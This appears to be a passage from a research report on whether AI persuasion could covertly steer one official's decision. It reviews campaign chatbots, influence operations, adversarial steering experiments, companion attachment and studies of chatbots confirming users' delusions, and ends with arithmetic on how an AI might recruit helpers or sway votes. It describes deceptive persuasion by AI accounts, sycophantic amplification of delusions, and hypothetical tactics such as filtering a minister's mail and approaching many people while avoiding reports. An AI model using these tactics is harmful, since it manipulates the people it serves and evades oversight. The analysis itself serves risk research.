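Accurate arguments reduced conspiracy theorists' belief by about a fifth, but the later studies did not try to talk anyone into a theory they firmly rejected. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest trying to sow doubt in sceptics as a next step. Until someone does, their results apply best to a minister who already half suspects her adviser, and much less to one who is sure he is loyal.

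## Whether laboratory persuasion carries over to ordinary life

Most of the people who talked with an AI in these experiments had signed up for a paid survey, so the AI never had to win their attention. In ordinary life, getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the difficulty is getting someone's attention at all. Tadepalli agrees, and argues that since every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, the effects should be visible if the models persuaded people in ordinary life as well as they do in studies. Tadepalli looked at elections and social media and found no sign of such effects.

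In October 2026, Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimated how persuasive current AI is overall on a four-level scale: the median human, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans, and superhuman. Linch's best guess puts current AI between the median human and the median professional, which is surprisingly low for models that beat champion debaters. Linch gives the experiments less weight than a general impression that AI persuasion seems to achieve little in the world, and is moderately uncertain about the estimate. Linch also counts capturing attention as part of persuasion, so an AI could be more persuasive than any professional once a conversation starts and still get a low overall rating.

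### Getting people to talk

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People must receive a message before they can accept it, so both steps limit how many the persuader wins over:

share won over = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it

Laboratory experiments set the first share at almost 100 per cent. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what it would be in practice in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In a survey experiment, they had found that a chatbot and a three-minute video each initially raised support for lower college tuition for immigrants in the United States illegally by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later.

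The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. The first cost about $200 and led to 55 conversations. The second offered $1 for talking. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two.

The test shows how hard it is for a stranger to start a political conversation between a person and an AI through an advertisement. People scroll past most advertisements, and some may have suspected a scam, so the share willing to discuss politics with an AI may be higher than one in 100. The result also tells us little about people who already talk to a chatbot every day.

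For a campaign, though, the low response rate limits how many people even a very persuasive chatbot can win over. If 100,000 people saw the paid advertisement, about 880 would exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. A chatbot that won over 5% of them would gain 44 supporters, and a perfect persuader would gain at most 880, because the other 99,000 or so people would never hear its arguments.

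### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues used these results to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, dividing the cost of reaching a person by the chance of persuading them. A conversation through the paid advertisement cost $2.64, so if one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect, each persuaded voter costs about $53. The table gives their estimates, and its last row applies a different assumption to the same figures.

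| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 in 100 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 in 100 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 in 100 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, keeping 1% of its survey effect | $0.05 | 5 in 10,000 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, keeping 14% | $0.05 | 7 in 1,000 | $7 |

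Simon reports the published cost per persuaded voter as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. This comparison depends heavily on an assumption about advertisements. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where people want the advertisement to end. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. They used the lowest answer, because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident, but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. With the median answer, a YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

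The price of advertising is uncertain too. The $100 figure is based on the $50 per thousand views that campaign professionals reported from the 2024 election. At Google's prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, even an advertisement that kept 1 per cent of its effect would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter.

Some of the assumptions may underestimate chatbots. The newer models that Chen and Kalla tested in late 2025 were more persuasive than campaign videos, and someone who chooses to have a conversation probably takes in more than someone waiting for an advertisement to finish. On the other hand, people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage with the chatbot than the survey panel was. The estimates also count people who came to support a policy as "voters", and changing someone's vote for president is usually harder.

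A campaign's reach matters as much as its price. The survey panel had about 110,000 American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain only about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes, perhaps fewer, because people respond more readily to a university than to most other senders. A month of YouTube advertisements would reach about 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes.

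For every 100,000 people shown an advertisement, the chatbot would gain about 44 votes and the video about 50. On these assumptions, a conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as a YouTube video, but it is so hard to get people to start one that the advantage disappears.

### Texts from a chatbot

In 2026, American campaigns tried to start such conversations by text message. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that a person usually writes the first text and an AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI".

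Few people replied. The table uses the senders' own figures, as reported by Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), NPR and the trade publication CMOtech.

| Sender | Reached | Replied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 people | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% |
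| aKillion and Subtext, Washington | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,400 | 2% |

Vector Political also told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. Both of its figures could be true if it texted the same people several times, since a person who ignores four texts and answers the fifth counts as someone who responded. Tadepalli cites another campaign that got replies from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted.

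These rates mostly reflect how people feel about political texts, not how persuasive the AI was, because people decided whether to reply before the AI had written anything. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five a day and found them "super, super annoying". Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with technology, doubted that AI could rescue a channel people already hate. aKillion and Subtext described their best response rate, 4.77 per cent, as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a usual rate of about 1 per cent, much the same as the AI campaigns achieved.

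Vector Political said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts, which is about as long as the conversations in the experiments. But people who spend that long texting a campaign probably care a lot about politics, so many of them will already have made up their minds.

### The side that bought the advertisements lost

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 cycle. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 of them, which had cost just under $80 million, with Republican candidates and their allies accounting for 83 per cent of the spending. These totals are undercounts, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI and most of the advertisements did not disclose it. After the election, Deck (2026),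 in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a total more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements.

Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people), won his Senate race in Texas. Tadepalli treats the result as evidence that the advertisements were ineffective. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

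The Republicans' AI advertisements may well have been ineffective, but the party's defeat doesn't show it, because voters had other reasons to turn against the Republicans. Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026) quotes the Pew Research Center, which found deep dissatisfaction with Donald Trump, even among some of his 2024 voters, and much more enthusiasm among Democrats. The advertisements might have won the party an extra point, made no difference, or lost it votes. Democrats hoped they would lose it votes. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), Democrats mostly avoided AI advertisements and held up the Republicans' as a sign that the party could not be trusted.

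The Wisconsin texts show why an election result is unreliable evidence of whether AI persuasion works. Defend Our Courts was supporting Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court, who won easily. Her victory doesn't prove that the texts worked, any more than the Republicans' defeat proves that AI advertisements fail. Only about 10,000 people replied to the chatbot. If it had won over one in five of them, she would have gained about 2,000 votes, far too few to explain her margin. According to the company that built it, the chatbot also drew only on the group's material, so it may have been much less capable than the models in recent experiments.

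Tadepalli has a better argument, based on polls. If AI advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This comparison accounts for some other explanations, such as Trump's unpopularity, which the polls already reflected. However, campaigns had been running AI advertisements for months, so the final polls would already have counted anyone who changed their mind in September.

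The polls were also wrong for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compares a Democratic lead of about 9 points in the last three weeks of polling with a final margin of about 14. Morris attributes most of the error to turnout, because pollsters had reached a representative group of people but misjudged which of them would vote. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, quotes the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos, who warned before the election that such gaps can come from late developments or from faulty polls. A five-point error in the Democrats' favor could easily hide a late Republican gain of one point, which is more than older campaign experiments would lead us to expect.

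An advertisement made with AI can't hold a conversation as a chatbot can, so even clear evidence that the advertisement failed would be little guide to how well chatbots persuade. To measure the advertisement's effect properly, a campaign would have to withhold it from randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those in areas where it ran.

### Persuaders in disguise

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most campaigns, but they also struggle to get noticed. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT to push political messages. Tadepalli describes the first report, which covered five operations and rated how far each had spread on a six-point scale. None scored above 2, which means that none gained traction with real audiences. Many operations got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own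 posts.

This is good evidence that fluent writing doesn't attract an audience by itself. It is weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because OpenAI can't report operations that it fails to detect or that use another developer's model. The first report also describes the models of 2024. Tadepalli gives a more recent example: a watchdog group found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a one-line slogan from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but nobody measured whether these accounts did.

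Researchers at the University of Zurich got a very different result when they secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, contractors had rated the same kind of argument by GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile. The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's members had not agreed to any of this, and the researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

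The percentile ranks the AI against other persuaders, so most people it argued with may still have kept their opinions. The comparison with OpenAI's test is also loose, because a contractor rating an argument is different from a person changing their mind. The AI could also claim whatever life story would help most, which an honest user can't do, so some of its success may have come from its lies rather than from better arguments.

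Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power or commit fraud would lie too. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people who aren't being paid to listen. But members of ChangeMyView had asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. Its success there fits Simon's view that persuading people is easy once they are listening.

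The failures elsewhere rule out some of the more dramatic claims about current AI. Campaign chatbots can't have won over most voters by text message in 2026, however persuasive they were, because the great majority of people never replied to them. Nobody seems to have found a cheap way to get a large population to pay attention to an AI. Smaller effects could have escaped notice, because a shift of a percentage point or two is hard to detect in an election, and someone whose mind changed during a private conversation may not remember where the new idea came from.

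### When people start the conversation

Many people now take their questions to an AI on their own initiative. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week. Some campaigns already worry about the answers. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. A case study described by Stocktonia attributes this partly to chatbots, which gave unflattering answers about him. That is hard to establish, because the chatbots may only have repeated what voters already thought. But if the answers lost him votes, counting AI advertisements or fake accounts would not have revealed it.

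In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how chatbots behave in everyday conversations when nobody has told them to persuade. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Language models played the users, replying in 15 styles, including arguing, venting and asking for advice. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five chatbots, some with an instruction to be persuasive and some without. They used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label persuasive techniques in the chatbots' replies, after checking its labels against those of human experts.

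Even without the instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The chatbots appealed to logic in 69 per cent of their replies, about three times as often as people did, and relied on encouragement when the subject was mental health. People were more likely to appeal to negative emotions or describe their own experience.

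These figures are less alarming than they sound. Giving a reason counts as an appeal to logic, so almost any helpful answer would qualify as persuasion. Chatbots also tend to write long answers, which leave room for more techniques. The study involved no real users and did not measure whether anyone's mind changed. Nobody had picked a conclusion for the chatbots to reach, so this was not steering. However, the audit suggests that steering would be hard to spot. People who consult a chatbot already expect reasons, encouragement and a recommendation, so a company could push them towards a particular choice without changing the chatbot's manner.

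The minister who consults an AI every morning is in this position. She has already taken Zaller's first step, because she reads most of what the AI tells her, so whether it can steer her depends almost entirely on what she accepts. Unanswered texts and ignored fake accounts show that people often don't take the first step, which is why an AI would struggle to influence a million strangers. But to get one signature, it would need the attention of only one person.

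Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, sit through long and detailed conversations, and trust the AI by default. The minister does all of these things too, so the experiments are a better guide to her than the midterms are. Tadepalli also calls them easy because people who join such studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The minister may not have strong beliefs about a routine contract either, but she does about an adviser she has trusted for years.

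## Whether long contact or trained steering does more than one conversation

The minister's AI would talk to her every morning for years, and it could learn from her reactions what works on her in particular. In a typical persuasion experiment, a general-purpose model had one conversation with a stranger. Researchers have tested these two advantages separately, by giving people the same chatbot for weeks and by training programs to steer people's choices.

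### A program trained to steer

The most direct test of trained steering used no words. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a program that influenced people only by controlling what they saw and what they earned. The researchers first trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task normally, so that it could predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. Because practising on real people would have taken far too long, they trained a second program, the adversary, against this model. The adversary scored whenever the model did what the researchers wanted. Once it had learned to control the model, the researchers had it set the rewards for real people who had not been part of its training.

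In the main task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent each time a smiley face appeared. The adversary had to make them favour one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Without that rule, it could have rewarded the target every time. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although equal rewards might have led them to choose it half the time.

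The adversary did this mainly by assigning rewards to the other square once a person had settled on the target and would not find them. It rewarded the target often at first and then only occasionally, which was enough to keep people choosing it. If they switched to the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often again.

If the adversary does equally well with either square as its target, people choose a given square 70 per cent of the time when it is the target and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. The adversary therefore determines about 40 choices in 100, well above the 16 people in 100 whose answers the chatbots determined in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. But the people in those experiments had opinions about immigration and wages, whereas nobody has a reason to prefer one square to the other.

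The result depended on how well the adversary's model matched its target. The adversary reached 76.4 per cent against its own model of people, about 6 points more than against real people, but only 55.2 per cent against a simple learning algorithm that did not behave like a person.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The adversary chose when the rarer shape appeared, but could not see how each person was responding. It showed that shape more often towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, 23 per cent more than the average of 9.5 when the rarer shape appeared at random. They still made errors on only about one trial in 30.

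The last task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, people received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. Another, trained by the same method to leave both sides with equal earnings, significantly narrowed the gap between them.

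### A competition to steer choices

The task with the two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether using mathematical models of choice would influence people more effectively than using the psychological principles that advertisers and governments already rely on. Researchers submitted programs that handed out the rewards, again 25 for each option, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people.

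*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning program, which was based on the hunch that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, and broke off the pattern if the person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The team also entered schedules fixed in advance, which could not react to anyone's choices. The best of these reached about 64 per cent, according to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account. Adapting to each person therefore added about 6 percentage points.

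The winning program swayed some people much more than others. When the researchers ranked the 262 people who faced it by how strongly it had swayed them, the person in 207th place showed only a weak preference for the target. People who kept trying both options earned about 28 cents, compared with 25 cents for everyone else.

The trained adversary and the hand-designed program used very different methods, yet both reached about 70 per cent. That may be close to the most anyone can achieve by timing rewards when both options must receive the same number of rewards. An AI that used other methods might go further.

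### From two squares to a dismissal

Several things made these choices easier to steer than the minister's. A wrong choice cost people a cent, so they had little reason to think hard. The program also controlled everything they learned about the two options, and hundreds of earlier players had supplied records of the same task. No such records exist for the minister's decision about whether to dismiss this adviser. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their model becomes unreliable when the adversary pushes people into situations that the original players never met, and a crisis over a colleague's loyalty would be such a situation.

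Small influences on behaviour have also tended to have less effect than expected outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents a choice, that estimated an average effect close to zero after adjusting for journals' preference for positive results. They also accept that their own program might work less well in real life, though they chose many of its settings arbitrarily and think better ones would make it more effective.

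Some of the tactics could still transfer, because they don't depend on the choice being trivial. An AI that screens the minister's post could let through evidence of the adviser's good work on days when she is too busy to read it, just as the adversary placed rewards where nobody would look. The greedy adversary in the trust game earned confidence before exploiting it, much like the trusted adviser in the 2026 scenario. But the adversary had ten rounds to practise on each person and could recover from a mistake. The minister will probably decide only once whether to dismiss her adviser, and a failed attempt to influence that decision could expose the AI.

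Trained steering seems more likely to work on decisions she makes often, with quick feedback and little thought. An AI could learn which headings make her open a document, or what time of day she approves requests without asking questions.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Long contact could give an AI both the information it needs for this and the user's affection. Barnes's companion test depends on people forming an emotional bond with an AI, and experiments in 2025 tested whether they do.

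*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials in the United Kingdom with 3,534 people in total. In one, 2,028 adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder by directly adjusting its internal activity. They call this adjustment a steering vector, meaning that it steers the model, not the user. Warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while cold versions were formal.

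At first, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it was greater with the warm versions. Twenty-three per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. Some people showed this pattern even with a cold chatbot. The researchers estimate that a warm chatbot caused the pattern in one additional person out of every 23, or one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. A month with a warm chatbot had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

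People became most attached to moderately warm versions, and the warmest versions put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly cooler than the version people became most attached to, and the researchers found that models had been getting warmer each year.

Repeated contact can shift a belief that a single conversation does not detectably change. After four weeks, people who had talked with a warm chatbot were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious than those who had talked with a cold one. After one conversation there was no detectable difference. The chatbots were not steering people toward this belief. The subject may be a special case, because a chatbot's claim to have feelings is some evidence about AI consciousness, however poor, whereas its charm is no evidence about a minister's adviser.

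Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not control how long people talked, so dependence may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. They also had no group that went without a chatbot. Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

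The two studies seem to disagree about personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and that the gap widened over the month. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people with personal topics than among those who could choose their own, though the difference disappeared among heavy users. The comparison groups may explain this, because people in Fang's could choose the topics they most wanted to discuss with a companion and may have done so, while those in Kirk's discussed British policy, which few would have chosen for four weeks.

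The part of Kirk and colleagues' reliance measure most relevant to steering is whether people acted on the chatbot's advice or used its information. People also said they felt comfortable telling it personal things, averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that AI is better than humans at getting people to reveal secrets they have an incentive to keep, according to a talk by Gausen (2025), *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. An adviser that talks to the minister every day would therefore easily learn about her. It is less clear how much that knowledge would help. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to how attached people became, though they easily noticed that it remembered them.

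### Harm in ordinary conversations

Experiments on volunteers can miss harm that is rare or that mainly affects people in crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used AI models to identify conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or let the chatbot make personal decisions for them. They also looked for signs that this had already happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

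| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted such a belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 300 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

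The figures are rough. The researchers checked the AI's ratings against human ones and found that more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case could be rated "severe" and still fall within that margin. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone had acted on Claude's advice unless the person mentioned it in the same chat. They therefore think the real harm is probably more common than they measured.

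The worst conversations often involved delusions. Earlier reports had linked long chats with AI to delusional beliefs, and Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations that seemed to fit this pattern. Some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Other users believed they were prophets or gods, and Claude agreed. Some people then ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or moved house, and most of them expressed no regret.

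In most groups of conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the chat went on. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. By contrast, people who asked Claude to judge a partner's behaviour or write their messages mostly kept asking for the same kind of help. This does not prove that Claude made the distortion grow, because someone whose delusion is already growing may want to talk about it for longer. Comparing these users with similar people who had nobody to agree with them, or who talked to a chatbot that disagreed, would help to separate the two explanations.

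In a separate sample of chats that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received more approval than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that uses ratings to improve its chatbot would therefore get little warning that users were adopting false beliefs.

### Choosing a belief or amplifying one

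Most of these people were not steered in this report's sense, because they already held the belief when Claude agreed with it. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing things outright. If a man who fears his neighbours had feared his employer instead, the same chatbot would probably have confirmed that fear. Nobody picked his conclusion in advance, and a chatbot that agrees with everything could not have led him to the opposite one.

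A steering party could still use amplification by choosing what to amplify. After ten years with her adviser, the minister probably has some doubts about him as well as many reasons to trust him. An AI could agree warmly whenever she voiced a doubt and respond to her praise with polite indifference. It would never have to introduce an accusation, and she would correctly remember the doubts as her own.

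This tactic amplifies an existing doubt, so if the minister has never doubted her adviser, the AI would first have to create one. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied provide little evidence of how often a chatbot could do that. They do show that some people will move far from where they started when nobody pushes back, even if they chose the direction themselves.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

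Until recently, nobody had published an experiment in which an AI argued for a conclusion chosen in advance with the same people over a long period. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports one. Participants used an assistant called OurAI, and their ratings of it rose before any persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. For participants with no view, the researchers randomly chose which side it argued.

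The persuasion had little effect on people's views. The assistant did follow its instructions, arguing its assigned side in significantly more conversations than in the comparison groups. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a liked and familiar AI could slowly persuade people without their noticing.

The result is surprising because single conversations about policy have moved opinions by 8 to 14 points. Secrecy may explain much of the difference. An AI that argues openly can fill a conversation with factual claims, but a hidden persuader has little chance to argue for a basic income when someone asks for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. Effects from the first weeks may also have faded by the end.

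The minister's AI would have fewer of these problems. Her adviser's work comes up every day and she expects the AI to comment on what her staff do, so it would have many chances to influence her opinion of him. She also gets many of her facts about him from the AI. By contrast, people can hear arguments about basic income anywhere, so controlling one assistant gives a persuader little control over what they know, and their answer also depends partly on their values. The experiment is therefore good evidence about slow pressure on political opinions but much weaker evidence about an AI that supplies the facts for a particular decision.

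Eight weeks is also short compared with the years that people may spend with one assistant. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study that followed new users of Replika, a companion chatbot, for 12 weeks. That study had only 28 participants and examined how they got on with the chatbot, not whether it could change their minds. Existing research lacks an experiment lasting many months in which an AI has earned people's trust by being right, controls much of what they read on a subject, learns from their reactions, and tries to get them to make a particular decision.

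### What researchers could test instead

Researchers can't ethically run the most informative version of that experiment. They can't spend a year turning an official against a loyal colleague, or test whether an AI companion could get a lonely person to stop speaking to their family, because if the attempt worked, the damage could outlast the study. Participants must also consent, but a study can't fairly test hidden influence if they know exactly what an AI will try to talk them into. The Zurich researchers who experimented on Reddit users without consent decided after the backlash not to publish their results. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent and monitored their participants' welfare throughout, but they were studying attachment and did not try to talk anyone into anything.

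In one close substitute, volunteers would agree to use an assistant for a year, knowing that it would sometimes favour one option for reasons unrelated to their interests, but not when. The researchers would limit this to choices where either answer is harmless, such as which of two equally good charities to support or which of two similar phones to buy. If they picked the favoured option at random, they could measure how many people would have chosen whichever option the assistant favoured. They could also train the assistant on the reactions of half the volunteers and test it on the other half, which would combine long contact with the method of Dezfouli and colleagues.

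To study weightier decisions, researchers could have officials spend several weeks running an imaginary ministry with an AI that is almost always right. Eventually the AI would tell them that a fictional adviser was disloyal, and the researchers would randomly decide whether the accusation was true. The researchers could then see who checked, what they checked and whether checking helped. People probably take less care in an exercise than in their own jobs, so the results might overstate the danger, but it would still be useful to know what effect different safeguards had.

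Gausen lists cheaper methods, including conversations with simulated users and the analysis of real chat logs, but considers randomised trials with people the best way to measure influence. This is because influence depends on the person, the setting and the length of contact. Even trials on delusions could be ethical if they tested whether a chatbot can protect users from delusions instead of whether it can cause them. A company could randomly give some consenting users a version of its chatbot that questions implausible beliefs and suggests talking to someone else, then compare them over several months with users of the ordinary version.

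## Whether small advantages can settle large decisions

The minister's decision depends on one person, but other decisions depend on a vote or need only one person out of many to agree. In those cases, a persuader can be almost sure of the result without knowing what any particular person will do.

### Majorities and volunteers

Suppose an AI talks with all 101 members of an assembly and gives each of them a 60 per cent chance of voting for a proposal. If they decide independently, the proposal passes about 98 per cent of the time. Each member still has a 40 per cent chance of voting against it, but it fails only if at least 51 do. With the same 60 per cent chance per member, a larger assembly would be even more likely to pass it.

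| Voters | Each 51% likely to vote yes | Each 55% likely | Each 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 11 | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 10,001 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet defended majority voting by showing that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large assembly will nearly always be right. The same arithmetic implies that a large assembly will nearly always choose the option an AI promotes if each voter is slightly more likely than not to vote for it.

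The vote would be a foregone conclusion only if the AI could also get the proposal rejected. Chatbots may already come close under ideal conditions, in which every voter talks with the same AI and hears nobody else before voting. The results of Chen and colleagues imply that an evenly split population would end up 61 per cent in favour of a policy if the AI argued for it, and 45 per cent in favour if the AI argued against it. A random assembly of 101 such people would approve the policy about 99 per cent of the time in the first case and reject it about 84 per cent of the time in the second.

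Some plans need only one helper, such as an employee willing to copy a confidential file. If an AI can approach 60 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The AI has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a helper, even though each person will almost certainly refuse. If it needs three helpers, its chance falls to 58 per cent.

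The argument that an AI could take over a country by backing many possible front men relies on this kind of choice. The AI could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin waited years for a war. On this argument, an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans would be persuasive enough. But the number of targets seems to matter more than the slight advantage in persuasiveness, since a human recruiter who succeeds with 3 people in 100 already has an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one helper among 60. The AI's main advantage would be that it could easily approach 60 people, or 6,000.

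### When people move together

These calculations assume that people decide independently, but members of an assembly read the same news and talk to each other. Suppose a scandal has a 20 per cent chance of breaking before the vote, and each member has a 40 per cent chance of voting yes if it breaks and a 65 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each member's overall chance of voting yes is still 60 per cent, but the proposal now passes only about 80 per cent of the time. A larger assembly would not make the result more certain for the AI, because the scandal would affect every member.

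National elections have the same problem. If ten million evenly divided voters decided independently, adding one percentage point to a candidate's share would make victory practically certain. But if events outside anyone's control shift the vote by 3 points in a typical election, the extra point raises the candidate's chance of winning only from 50 to 63 per cent, and it would take about 5 points to make victory 95 per cent likely.

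Shared circumstances can also make a search for helpers fail. Suppose the 60 people all work for one company, and there is an even chance that the company has warned them well enough that none will agree. If it hasn't, each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing. Each person's overall chance of agreeing is still 5 per cent, but the AI now finds a helper only about half the time. It could reduce this risk by choosing people who have little in common.

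Suppose each person who refuses has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and one report is enough to end the search. If the AI approached people one at a time, it would have only about a 70 per cent chance of finding its helper before someone reported it.

A group of firm opponents makes a vote much harder to steer. In the table below, there are still 101 voters, and each persuadable voter still has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, but the rest will vote no whatever they hear.

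| Firm opponents | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 30 | 3% |

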